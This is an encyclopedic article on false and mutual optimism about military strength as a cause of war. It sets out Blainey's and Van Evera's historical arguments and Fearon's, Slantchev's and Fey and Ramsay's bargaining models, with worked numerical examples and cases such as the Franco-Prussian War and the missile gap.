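# False optimism about relative military strength as a cause of war

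## Why a disagreement about strength can block a peaceful deal

False optimism about relative military strength is a standard explanation for war. Two governments in a dispute disagree about how a war between them would go, and at least one of them expects more from fighting than it is likely to get. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin this way, and Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), counted false optimism among five conditions that make war more likely. In this literature, a side's relative strength is its probability of winning a war against the other, given its forces, skill, allies and staying power. The two sides' true probabilities add up to one, but the governments' estimates of them may not.

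### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys much of what the two sides fight over. Using data on 60 countries over 150 years, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of War* that a war of average intensity goes with a fall in output of close to 10 percent where the fighting takes place and a rise in consumer prices of about 20 percent. The International Monetary Fund estimates that output falls by an average of roughly 7 percent over five years and that the damage lasts more than a decade, as Reuters reported in *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026). If two governments agree on how a war would probably end, they could in principle sign a treaty that reflects that outcome, avoid the war and share what they save. This raises the question of why governments ever fight.

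The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He imagines two players who must divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. Both players would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Political scientists call this set of settlements the bargaining range.

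Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There must be a single true probability that one side would win, even if the governments disagree about what it is. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of winning everything to a certain half. And they must be able to divide the stake, or to offset an uneven division with money or concessions on other issues. The third assumption looks the weakest, because some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon replies that most disputes have many parts and that states have often settled them with payments, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. When leaders cannot compromise, he thinks the reason is usually domestic politics and rarely the nature of the stake.

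A ruler who enjoys the gains of war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses may lose nothing by fighting, and so may have little reason to prefer a peaceful deal. In the Modern War Institute's *The five reasons wars happen*, Christopher Blattman of the University of Chicago lists unaccountable rulers and ideology as separate causes of war, alongside uncertainty, bias and shifts in power. He also warns against studying only the disputes that ended in war. In the fifteen years before 1914, the European powers went through crises in Sudan, Bosnia and, twice, the Balkans without a continental war. Disputes normally end in compromise, so an explanation of war has to identify what prevented one.

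### The bargaining range

Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), illustrate Fearon's argument with a border dispute. Governments A and B divide a territory of size 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war costs them cA and cB, measured in the same units as the territory. A can therefore expect p − cA from war, and B 1 − p − cB.

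Suppose A's probability of winning a war, p, is 0.8, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory. War is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. A will accept any border that gives it at least 0.7 of the territory, and B will accept any border that gives A at most 0.9, so any division between those two points is a possible peace. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs. A change in p shifts the range but doesn't change its width.

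If the existing border lies outside the range, one government would rather fight than accept it, but its rival would rather move the border than go to war, so the border moves. The two governments cannot both prefer war to the existing border, because their payoffs from war add up to less than the whole territory. Even a government that is certain to lose a war has something to bargain with. If p is 1, A would still lose 0.1 in conquering B, so B may be able to keep up to a tenth of the land in return for sparing A that loss.

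The terms cA and cB also reflect resolve, which is how much damage a government will accept to get its way. Fearon points out that they measure the damage of war relative to what each side could win. If government A cares more about the territory, and so is more resolved, the same casualties produce a smaller cA.

### Two possible worlds

Slantchev then drops the assumption that both governments know p. A wins with probability pH if it is strong and with a lower probability, pL, if it is weak. A puts the probability that it is strong at qA, and B puts it at qB.

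Suppose pH = 0.8 and pL = 0.3, and the costs remain 0.1 each. If everyone knew that A was strong, the bargaining range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, as before. If everyone knew that A was weak, it would run from 0.2 to 0.4. A deal is possible in either case, but the two ranges do not overlap. If A is confident that it is strong and B is confident that A is weak, A will demand at least 0.7 and B will offer at most 0.4, so they cannot agree.

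Most governments are less than certain, so each has to average over the two worlds. A's expected payoff from war is

qA × (pH − cA) + (1 − qA) × (pL − cA) = pL − cA + qA × (pH − pL).

This is what A would get if it were weak, plus a bonus for being strong, weighted by how likely A thinks that is. B's expected payoff is

1 − pL − cB − qB × (pH − pL),

or what B would get against a weak opponent, less a penalty in case the opponent is strong. No border can satisfy both governments if these two payoffs add up to more than 1, the whole of the territory. Adding them and cancelling terms leaves Slantchev's condition for war:

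(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB.

Two cases show how this works. In both, B thinks the probability that A is strong is 0.3, and only A's confidence in its own strength differs.

| | A very confident | A less confident |
|---|---|---|
| A's belief that A is strong (qA) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B's belief that A is strong (qB) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A's estimate of its own chance of winning | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B's estimate of its own chance of winning | 0.55 | 0.55 |
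| A's expected payoff from war | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B's expected payoff from war | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the two payoffs | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Left side of the condition, against total costs of 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Result | no deal | a deal exists |

When A is very confident, it will not accept less than 0.65 of the territory. B expects to get 0.45 by fighting, so it will not let A have more than 0.55. A's minimum is 0.10 more than B will concede, so they go to war. When A is less confident, it will accept 0.50, and any border that gives A between 0.50 and 0.55 avoids war.

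In the peaceful case, both governments still think they would probably win. Their estimates, 60 percent and 55 percent, cannot both be right, but a deal is still possible because the losses from war are larger than the disagreement. A disagreement can block a settlement only if it is at least as large as the total losses the two sides would avoid by not fighting.

The two governments do not both have to think they will probably win. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), note that the two estimates need only be inconsistent with each other. Suppose A is sure that it is strong, while B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak. A puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, and B puts its own at only 45 percent. If each subtracts 0.10 for its losses from fighting, A values war at 0.70 and B values it at 0.35. The total is 1.05, which is more than the 1.00 there is to divide.

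### What moves the condition

The term qA − qB is the extent of the disagreement, and only this gap matters, so beliefs of 0.7 and 0.1 are as dangerous as beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3. If A is 90 percent sure of its strength and B agrees, there is no danger of war in this model, because A demands at least 0.65 and B will concede up to 0.85. If A is less confident of its own strength than B is, the term is negative and war cannot occur, since B will offer more than A would have dared to ask. Slantchev gives rival military doctrines as one possible source of a gap. A may have reason to trust an army it has built for attack, while B has reason to believe that its defence will stop that kind of attack, though they cannot both be right.

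The effect of the disagreement depends on pH − pL, the difference that the unknown fact would make on the battlefield. Two general staffs may disagree sharply about the quality of one division in an army of a hundred divisions and still expect much the same war. But even a modest disagreement about whether a large ally will join in, or whether an untested weapon works, can leave no deal that both governments would accept. If pH − pL is smaller than the total cost of war, the two bargaining ranges overlap and some border will suit both governments whatever they believe.

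If the costs on the right side of the inequality are high enough, they outweigh any disagreement. With the numbers above, the left side can never exceed 0.5, its value when A is certain that it is strong and B is certain that A is weak. If the total cost of war is more than 0.5, even those two governments would settle. This result is hard to reconcile with wars that ruined everyone in them. Slantchev concedes that the basic model has this problem. Part of his answer is that costs can build up during a war until they exceed the value of the prize, even if each decision to continue made sense when the leaders made it.

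The inequality also depends on the costs that leaders expect, which may be far below the actual costs. If both governments in the peaceful case, with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3, expected a short war at half the cost, 0.05 each, war would be worth 0.55 to A and 0.50 to B, and no deal would satisfy both. Doubling the value that both governments place on the territory would have the same effect, because the costs are measured relative to that value. A given disagreement is therefore more dangerous when both sides have high resolve.

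Mistaken beliefs about cost cannot rule out every peaceful deal on their own, however. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, observe that when governments are uncertain only about costs, there is always some peaceful agreement that both prefer to war. If the two sides agree on who would win, the left side of the condition is zero, so any positive cost, however badly they underestimate it, leaves a bargaining range. They may still fail to reach a deal, because neither knows how much the other would concede. When they disagree about strength, there may be no deal that both prefer to war.

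The same logic also suggests how wars end. Wittman (1979) argued in *How a War Ends* that fighting continues unless both sides believe that a settlement would leave them better off. Suppose A, very confident at the start, is in fact strong and wins its early battles. These defeats persuade B, as no argument before the war could, to raise its belief in A's strength from 0.3 to 0.6. If further fighting would cost the same as before, the left side of the condition falls to 0.15, and the governments can agree on a border that gives A between 0.65 and 0.70.

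### False optimism and mutual optimism

Writers on war use "optimism" for two different things. False optimism is a fault in one government's judgement, when it expects a war to go better (more likely won, shorter or with smaller losses) than the evidence available at the time warranted. Mutual optimism is a relation between two governments' beliefs. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, compare several definitions of it. One requires the two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory to add up to more than one. A stricter one requires that there be no settlement both sides prefer to fighting. The peaceful case in the table meets the first definition but not the second. The second is more useful here because it identifies the beliefs that rule out a deal. Under this definition, two governments are mutually optimistic when their expected gains from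 war add up to more than there is to divide, whether or not either belief is unreasonable.

Neither kind of optimism implies the other. Suppose A is weak and has ample evidence of it, but is 90 percent sure that it is strong. A's optimism is false, but if B shares A's belief, B hands over a large piece of territory and nobody fights.

Mutual optimism does not require both sides to be wrong. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) models a case in which one government knows its own strength exactly and the other has to guess. In the terms used above, A is strong and knows it, so its estimate of 80 percent is correct. B mistakenly gives only a 0.3 probability that A is strong. War is worth 0.70 to A and 0.45 to B, so no border satisfies both. Because B is fairly confident that A is weak, it offers 0.2, the least a weak A would accept. A, being strong,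 rejects the offer and fights.

Even B may have reasoned well. If three in ten armies that looked like A's from the outside had proved to be strong, then B was right to put the probability at 0.3 and was simply unlucky. In that case there is mutual optimism without false optimism. The outbreak of a war, or the loser's surprise, is therefore not enough to show that the losing side's leaders were foolish. Showing that requires separate evidence about what they knew and how they interpreted it. Theorists disagree about the harder question of whether B should have revised its estimate on seeing that A was ready to fight.

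Wars of this kind have four competing explanations. The first is false optimism, the historians' claim that leaders about to go to war have repeatedly expected more than their evidence supported. The second is hidden information. A government knows things about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not, and has reasons to conceal or exaggerate them. The third, from psychologists, is overconfidence, the tendency to overrate one's own ability or chances, or to be surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. The fourth does not require a disagreement about present strength. A government that has a temporary advantage, or sees a period of weakness ahead, may attack because it expects a worse war or a worse bargain if it waits.

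## The historical case that wars begin in false optimism

Historians made a version of this argument well before political scientists formalized it mathematically. Blainey's *The Causes of War* came out in 1973, more than twenty years before Fearon's article. It surveys every international war since 1700, when Sweden fought Denmark (Kirkus Reviews, 1973). Blainey compared how wars began with how they ended, without building a statistical model, and rejected popular explanations when he found too many counter-examples. His main finding was that leaders on both sides usually entered a war expecting to win.

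### War as a dispute about measurement

Blainey calls war "a dispute about the measurement of power" and compares diplomats to merchants in a bazaar that has no accepted currency. How much each government demands for a concession, and how much it will offer for one, depends on how strong it thinks it is. If two governments hold contradictory estimates of their strength, the demand and the offer may be too far apart for a deal.

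Trade figures can show a government that its currency is overvalued, so that it can devalue, but no such figures exist for military power. Admitting weakness also humiliates a government in front of an armed rival. A weakened country can therefore go on for years conceding less than a war would force it to, as long as nobody insists on fighting. This could end in war, as it did in Blainey's "death-watch wars" of the eighteenth century. When a new ruler came to the throne or civil unrest broke out, the kingdom usually bargained as if nothing had changed, while its rivals thought it much weaker. Each side then demanded more than the other would yield, and each expected to win.

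Blainey argues that a disagreement about relative strength both wrecks diplomacy and makes the two sides willing to fight. To him, saying that the breakdown of diplomacy led to war, as some historians do, is like saying that the end of winter led to spring. He explains the return of peace in the same way. Fighting shows which side is stronger, and once the enemies agree on that, they have a reason to negotiate. Blainey credits the German sociologist Georg Simmel with recognizing in 1904 that exact knowledge of two rivals' comparative strength would be the best way to prevent a war, but that often only the war can provide it.

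Disagreement about relative strength is dangerous only between countries that have a dispute to settle. Prussia and Afghanistan probably had contradictory ideas of their relative power in the nineteenth century, but this didn't matter because they had nothing to fight over.

### The seven factors

By strength Blainey means much more than a count of soldiers. A review of the book for the Hoover Institution lists seven factors that leaders weigh when they choose between war and peace:

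- military strength, and the ability to apply it in the likely theatre of war
- how outside nations would behave
- unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
- memories of what earlier wars were like
- prosperity, and whether the economy could sustain the war
- nationalism and ideology
- the personality and mental qualities of the leaders

Jane Takes on History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022) points out that the first five of these seven factors are judgements, which leaders often get wrong. The last two, nationalism and personality, affect how leaders make those judgements.

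The third factor explains why Blainey rejects the popular theory that rulers start foreign wars to distract people from trouble at home. Discord makes a government less confident of winning, so he expects it to avoid war.

The list omits what the war is about. Blainey considers motives unimportant, but in the bargaining model the stakes matter as much as the costs. The list's breadth also makes the theory hard to refute, because after almost any war a historian could find at least one of the seven factors that one side had misjudged.

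### Why preponderance might be safer than balance

Blainey finds that the wars with the most lopsided endings led to the longest periods of peace. Many writers on diplomacy have held instead that an even balance of power keeps the peace, but Blainey argues that they looked only at the months before wars, when power is hardest to measure. It is much easier to see who is stronger at the end of a war.

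| War | How it ended, in Blainey's account | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish Succession | Inconclusive | A new general war within 5 years |
| Austrian Succession (to 1748) | Inconclusive | A new general war after 8 years |
| Seven Years War (to 1763) | British victory at sea, stalemate in Europe | Britain and France at war again after 15 years |
| French Revolutionary Wars (to 1802) | France dominant on land, Britain at sea | War again after little more than a year |
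| Napoleonic Wars (to 1815) | Decisive | No general war for a century, though several smaller ones |
| Franco-Prussian War (to 1871) | Decisive | No war between the great powers of western Europe until 1914 |
| First World War (to 1918) | Decisive | A new general war after about 20 years |
| Second World War (to 1945) | Decisive | No general war since |

The First World War doesn't fit the pattern well. Blainey counts it among the most decisive wars, yet the peace that followed lasted only about five years longer than the one after 1763. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's latest edition, Lehmann calls Germany's defeat in 1918 indecisive. That would make the war fit the pattern, but the argument is circular if the reason for calling the war indecisive is that the peace was short. There is also a simpler explanation for the long periods of peace, which is that a country that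 has lost its army cannot start a war, whatever its leaders believe about their strength.

Blainey accepts that agreement about relative strength rarely lasts a generation. He attributes this partly to changes in belief, as memories fade, legends gloss over the defeat, and new leaders blame it on the old ones. He also attributes it to changes in strength itself, through military reorganisation, new technology and new alliances, but his survey does not separate the two kinds of change.

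In the bargaining model, a lopsided balance is no safer in itself, because it shifts the bargaining range without widening it. Suppose A knows it has a 90 percent chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 35 percent when its true chance is 10 percent. The two estimates add up to 1.25, so if the war would cost the two sides 0.20 in total, no deal can satisfy both. Preponderance helps only if governments make smaller mistakes when the gap between them is large, a plausible assumption on which Blainey's claim depends.

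The fourth edition of Blainey's book, published in 2025, covers the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and ends with 49 numbered conclusions. According to Lehmann, it now lists eight factors that leaders weigh before a war. Blainey still insists that no war is accidental. He argues that leaders choose to fight, but often don't intend the war to be so long or bloody, or to end in their own defeat.

### Illusions of victory and illusions of cheap war

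Blainey's theory is about a disagreement between two governments, which makes it a theory of mutual optimism. Van Evera looks at the errors of each government separately and divides false optimism into two kinds.

An illusion of victory is a false belief that one's own side will win. A government can overrate its own forces, underrate the enemy's will to fight, or misjudge which allies will join the war. It may then start a war it would have avoided if it had foreseen defeat. It may also end up in a war it did not intend, because a government that thinks its rival is weak tends to treat the rival's threats as bluff. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Russian war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, said that the Japanese were only putting on airs and would not dare to fight. In October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur dismissed China's warning that it would enter the Korean War as "just blackmail",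 shortly before Chinese armies drove his forces back.

Some false optimism is about how few losses a war will bring. In 1899, Britain's governor of the Cape Colony asked how "mere farmers" could stand up to regular troops, and the war against the Boers killed 22,000 British soldiers. Van Evera does not find this illusion before every war, and sometimes people overestimate the losses instead. Most published forecasts of American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War ranged from 1,000 to 10,000, but the United States lost 146 in battle.

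Van Evera surveyed thirty wars and claims that every major war from 1740 onwards began after "at least some" false optimism about which side was stronger. His evidence is mostly what leaders and officers said beforehand, compared with what happened.

| War | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States against Britain, 1812 | John C. Calhoun, a congressman, predicted the seizure of Upper Canada and part of Lower Canada in four weeks | The invasions of Canada failed |
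| Japan against China, 1937 | The Japanese army expected to win in three months with five divisions at most | China was still fighting when Japan surrendered in 1945 |
| Soviet Union against Finland, 1939 | Soviet diplomats said it would be over in three days | The Finns held the invaders near the border through the winter |
| North Korea against South Korea, 1950 | Kim Il Sung expected to be winning in three days and to finish within a month | Three years of war left Korea divided |
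| United States in Vietnam | In 1961 the defence secretary and military chiefs thought 205,000 troops would do | 543,000 were not enough |
| Israel in Lebanon, 1982 | General Ariel Sharon said the troops would be home in six weeks | They stayed three years |

This collection is impressive, but "at least some" false optimism is easy to find. A government at war employs hundreds of generals, ministers and diplomats, and a historian can probably find one who was overconfident. Many of the quotations are also boasts to soldiers, parliaments or allies. Kim, for example, was asking Stalin for support and had good reason to make the war sound easy. The planning figures are better evidence, because a government that expects a long war has little reason to plan for too few troops.

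Van Evera blames the errors partly on nationalism, which leads people to believe that they are brave and their enemies cowardly, and partly on secrecy and rapid military change, which make armies hard to compare. He argues that states seldom fight when both sides know who would win and what each would lose, so governments should disclose more about their forces and deceive less.

### France and Prussia in 1870

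The Franco-Prussian War is one of the clearest cases for both authors. In July 1870 a relative of the Prussian king became a candidate for the Spanish throne, and France objected because it did not want a Prussian ally on its southern border. The candidate withdrew, but the French government then demanded that the king promise never to consent to the candidacy again, and he refused. Otto von Bismarck, the king's chief minister, published a shortened account of the refusal that made it read like an insult. France declared war on 19 July.

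The French expected to fight on German soil. Van Evera reports that the army gave its officers maps of Prussia but none of France, and that the foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, promised to be on the Rhine "in a few days". Military advisers told the Empress Eugénie that the offensive would cut Germany in two. The French had some grounds for confidence, because their infantry had a rifle with a much longer range than the Prussian one, and the government hoped for help from Italy and from Austria-Hungary, which Prussia had beaten in 1866.

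Prussia was also confident, and it had better reason to be. Its successful war against Austria had tested its conscript army, its general staff and its use of railways to bring troops to the front. It also had defensive treaties with the south German states.

Those states fought beside Prussia, and neither Italy nor Austria-Hungary joined France. The French had been right about the rifle, which killed a great many Germans, but the Prussians had better artillery and got far more men to the frontier. On 2 September Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan with an entire army. A new republican government in Paris refused to give up territory and fought on for almost five months. Germany then annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine.

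France's defeat alone does not prove false optimism. The political scientist Jack Levy proposed a stricter test in a 1983 article, which Knowledge Should Be Free's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (2021) summarises. An estimate of the military balance counts as a misperception if it was wrong and at least one of these is also true: the leaders ignored the uncertainties, something other than reasoning distorted the estimate, or it was grossly wrong and bad luck does not explain the error.

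The French estimate fails this test. The French military attaché in Berlin had been reporting on the quality of the Prussian army since 1866. Prussia's treaties with the south German states had been public since 1867, and France had no signed alliance with either of the powers it was counting on. Prussia's belief that it would win was reasonable and correct, so this was a case of mutual optimism in which only the French optimism was false.

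A French government that judged its odds of winning more accurately could have accepted the candidate's withdrawal and claimed a diplomatic victory. That might not have prevented a war for good, because Bismarck was willing to fight and might have found another occasion.

### The crises that ended in peace

Blattman's warning against studying only disputes that ended in war applies to both Blainey and Van Evera. To show that false optimism causes war, they would also need to know how common it was in disputes that governments settled peacefully.

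A study of wars alone cannot show whether false optimism makes war more likely. In a hypothetical set of 100 serious crises, 20 end in war, and historians find false optimism in 18 of those 20. If they would also find it in 72 of the 80 peaceful crises, the chance of war is 20 percent with or without optimism. If they would find it in only 24 of the 80, the chance of war is about 43 percent with optimism and 3 percent without it.

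Van Evera admits that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, and he bases his view that it is much rarer in peacetime on "a general reading of history". He also knows the textbook rule against choosing only cases in which the outcome to be explained occurred, but writes of this and similar rules that he has "never found these rules useful".

Blainey has a partial answer, because he studies the end of each war as well as its beginning. The same two rivals disagree about their relative strength when they start fighting and agree when they stop, which gives him a real comparison. But most crises that end peacefully do so without a battle to show which side is stronger, and his theory has to explain those as well.

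In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) complains that scholars are drawn to studying conflict and know little about how accurately peaceful neighbours see each other. He suspects that good relations owe more to routine and tight constraints than to accurate perception. If he is right, many governments at peace may hold inflated ideas of their strength that are never tested.

Jervis also suggests that the causation may run backwards. A government that sees no hope in diplomacy and expects its military position to get worse may talk itself into believing that it can win now, because otherwise it would face an intolerable dilemma. Levy similarly observes that a long-standing lack of confidence can turn into overconfidence as a crisis deepens. If optimism arises this way, historians would find it before most wars even if it had caused few of them. They can check by looking at estimates made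 well before the crisis. French hopes of an Austrian alliance pass this check, since they were years old by 1870. But many of the boasts that Van Evera quotes date from the last weeks before the fighting or its first days.

Not every attacker expects to win. In 1904 the Japanese army gave itself an even chance against Russia, and the navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan attacked because its position was deteriorating and it hoped to extend its influence over its neighbours. According to Jervis, Japan's leaders overrated their chances against the United States in 1941 but would probably have fought anyway, because they thought that giving up China would end Japan's status as a great power. Van Evera agrees that they were not confident of victory. Both wars still fit his claim about every major war, because Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941 badly underrated Japan. In 1941,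 however, Japan made the decision to attack.

### Overrating a rival, and the missile gap

Governments also make the opposite mistake of overrating a rival, and Levy describes two ways this can lead to war. A frightened government may build up its forces, which alarms the rival and starts an arms race. Or it may make concessions, and the rival may conclude that the government will never fight.

The supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-known modern case. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. American intelligence agencies later projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 such missiles ready to fire by mid-1961. The Soviet government encouraged the impression of great strength and tried to hide the real figures. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the official estimates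 contributed to the scare but did not cause it, and blames the effect of the Soviet successes on analysts, politicians and the public.

In September 1961, with much better evidence, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. They concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen to build only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it worked on a better design. Air Force intelligence dissented and held to about 50. Even the lower estimate was probably too high, since a later assessment published by the State Department found that only four first-generation launchers were deployed, all at one site. British analysts came closer to the truth with much the same raw intelligence, so the American error was partly one of interpretation.

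Van Evera uses this episode in his reply to the objection about peaceful cases. He argues that when governments misjudge a rival in peacetime, they usually overrate it. Besides the missile gap, he cites three British panics about French naval power between 1847 and 1861, the American fear of a "bomber gap" in the 1950s, and NATO's persistent pessimism about Soviet conventional forces. If these cases are typical, governments are too pessimistic in peacetime and too optimistic on the eve of war, so false optimism does correlate with war, as his argument requires. He accepts that false pessimism can also cause wars, but thinks the caution it produces usually outweighs the fear.

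This is the best answer either author has, but it is still a short list of British and American examples. The examples may also reflect what officials had reason to say rather than what they believed. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes, observes that armed forces have to justify the money they demand and that some exaggerate the hostility of other countries. He adds that they tend towards optimism in wartime but not in peacetime. An air force that wants more missiles has reason to stress the enemy's strength in peacetime and to sound confident once war begins, even if its private estimate has not changed.

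Crises that could have led to war but did not are a more useful comparison. One was the confrontation over Berlin that began in 1958. It overlapped with the missile gap, and for most of that time the Americans overrated Soviet missile strength. Another was the Munich crisis of 1938. Blainey writes that Germany's estimate of its strength contradicted the British and French estimates, and that war was the likely way to resolve the contradiction. But Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia. According to Van Evera, Britain conceded partly because British civilians exaggerated German air power. Both crises fit his view that overrating a rival makes a government cautious, at least for a time.

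Munich fits his remedy less well. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have gone to war much earlier, when the balance was in their favour. Better information about German aims and the German air force might have led to war sooner.

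## Whether two rational governments can both expect to win

Blainey and Van Evera mostly put optimism down to bad judgement. Blainey, for example, blamed moods "which cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon asked whether two governments that reason well could disagree just as badly about who would win. If they can, better judgement would not be enough to prevent wars.

### Private information and reasons to mislead

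If both players in Fearon's $100 game were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could give both that much. Fearon considers three ways governments might come to hold such estimates. Emotion or nationalism may distort their judgement. Analysts on the two sides may reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is very complicated. Or each government may have private information, such as the quality of its army, its war plan or an ally's promises.

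Game theorists use a standard of rationality under which fully rational governments can disagree only if they have private information. John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information should give an uncertain event the same probability. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that people who meet this standard cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates differ, the difference cannot be common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on. The standard is severe. Two general staffs that read the same reports and disagree about the value of tanks would fail it, though most people would call both reasonable.

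Private information does not explain war by itself. Each government knows that its rival has secrets too, so it should distrust its own estimate. If the two pooled what they knew, they would reach the same estimate and could find a deal that both preferred to fighting. Fearon argues that they don't pool it because governments want good terms as well as peace. A weak government can get better terms by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may keep quiet because its rival could prepare for an attack it knew about.

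He tests this with a model in which government A seizes some territory and government B decides whether to fight for it. Before the seizure, B can announce what it would fight over. If A believed these announcements and took less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whether or not it was willing to fight, and A would learn nothing. So A ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

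A government can show a rival more about its strength and resolve through risky or burdensome actions than through words alone. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such an action is informative only if a weaker or less determined government would hesitate to take it, often because doing so risks war. Trying to convince a rival can therefore cause the war the government meant to avoid. Sometimes a government sends the signal by fighting, as when a rising country seeks a war to show that it is stronger than others think.

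Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan's intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in northeast Asia, and Japanese leaders knew how much their own forces had improved over the previous decade. The Russians knew little of this and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan would have accepted a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could have ruined its plan for winning by revealing it. Britain, Japan's ally, judged Japanese strength better than the other European powers did, as one would expect if Russia misjudged Japan because it lacked information. But many Russians also held the Japanese army in contempt, so prejudice may explain part of the misjudgment.

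Fearon also corrects Blainey on one point: a disagreement about strength is not necessary for war, because misjudging a rival's resolve can be enough.

### Learning from a rival's willingness to fight

Fearon explains why talk may not close the gap between two governments' estimates of their relative strength. But governments also watch what their rivals do. In 2007 Fey and Ramsay argued that a rational government should learn from its rival's willingness to fight, and that this alone is enough to end mutual optimism.

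The argument begins with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. Each then says whether they want to play. If both do, each pays a fee of less than a sixth of a dollar, and the player with the higher number wins a dollar from the other. If they tie, neither wins anything. If either declines to play, no money changes hands.

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play with a 4 or more. A 4 beats three of the six numbers Bob might have and loses to two, which gives her an average gain of a sixth of a dollar before the fee. But Bob thinks the same way, so he also plays only with a 4, 5 or 6. Against those numbers a 4 can tie at best, so Alice should decline with a 4, and so should Bob. That leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can do no better than tie. Once the 5s drop out, a 6 meets only another 6, and both players would pay the fee for a certain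 tie, so neither plays, whatever they roll.

The same thing happens if the numbers measure military strength. Suppose each government privately draws a strength score from 0 to 100, and the peaceful alternative to war is an equal split. At first, both plan to fight if they score above 50. A government with a score of 51 would probably beat an average rival, but an average rival won't fight. Nearly all the rivals that will fight are stronger, so it would win at most half its wars and also suffer the losses of fighting, which makes the split a better choice. When it drops out, the governments with slightly higher scores become the weakest of those still willing to fight, so they drop out too, and the threshold keeps rising until nobody fights.

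The general proof does not depend on scores or thresholds. Take all the situations in which the two governments would go to war, and average over them. Their average chances of winning add up to 1. So do their average shares of the peaceful settlement, since a settlement destroys nothing. If both prefer war, each side's chance of winning, less its costs, must be at least as large as its share of the settlement. Adding the two sides together gives

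1 − (cA + cB) ≥ 1,

which is impossible if war costs anything.

Two governments can still both have good news. Both might draw a score of 90 on the same day. But neither can tell that day from one on which its rival drew a 95, so fighting has to be the better choice on average over all the days that look the same. Economists had already proved similar results about financial markets, where a rational buyer should wonder why a well-informed stranger is eager to sell a share.

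### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- War happens only if both governments choose it, and either can have the peaceful settlement instead.
- The terms of that settlement do not depend on which government backed down.
- War is costly to both sides.
- When they are about to fight, both governments know it, and each knows that the other knows.
- They have common prior beliefs. Before receiving any secret information, both would have given the same probability to every possible state of the world.
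- They draw the right conclusions from what they know.

Fey and Ramsay do not claim that every real crisis meets these conditions. They chose the first two to exclude other causes of war, and they give an example of what happens without the second. In the example, two governments have no secrets, and both know that they are equally likely to win a war. Each can stand firm or negotiate. If only one stands firm, it gets the whole prize. If both negotiate, they share the prize equally. If both stand firm, they fight, and each suffers losses worth less than half the prize. Each does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight.

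The last assumption can be relaxed considerably. The theorem still holds if governments sometimes ignore bad news or fail to infer anything from the absence of a report they should have expected, but it fails if a government rules out the truth, for instance by being sure of victory in a war it is bound to lose.

The assumption that governments share prior beliefs matters more. Suppose that two governments start with different views about whether a new weapon favours the attacker, and that neither has secret information that explains the difference. When one sees that the other is ready to fight, it can conclude that its rival is mistaken and remain as confident as before. Fey and Ramsay prove that a model with different priors is mathematically equivalent to one in which governments share a prior but process information badly. They prefer the second kind because the first doesn't explain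 where the disagreement comes from.

The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the conclusion drawn from it, that mutual optimism is not a coherent rationalist explanation for war. If both governments must consent to a war that each finds costly, private information alone cannot make them fight. Their optimism would have to come from different starting assumptions or from faulty reasoning.

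Governments may often fail to infer anything from a rival's willingness to fight. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, models governments that make this mistake and compares them to bidders who suffer from the "winner's curse". When several people bid for an object of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most. Bidders often fail to allow for this and pay too much. A government that makes the same mistake would overrate its chances in war, but it would not be fully rational.

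### Whether a government can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar objected in 2011 that the theorem's peaceful result comes from an assumption in Fey and Ramsay's model that either government can impose the peaceful settlement, even if its rival would rather fight.

A case in which neither government has any secrets illustrates the problem. The two governments have equal chances of winning, and war would cost each of them 0.25 of the prize, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The second government would do better by fighting, and in a real crisis it could attack. In the model it can't, because the first government's choice of settlement is final. The absence of war here therefore doesn't depend on what either side believes.

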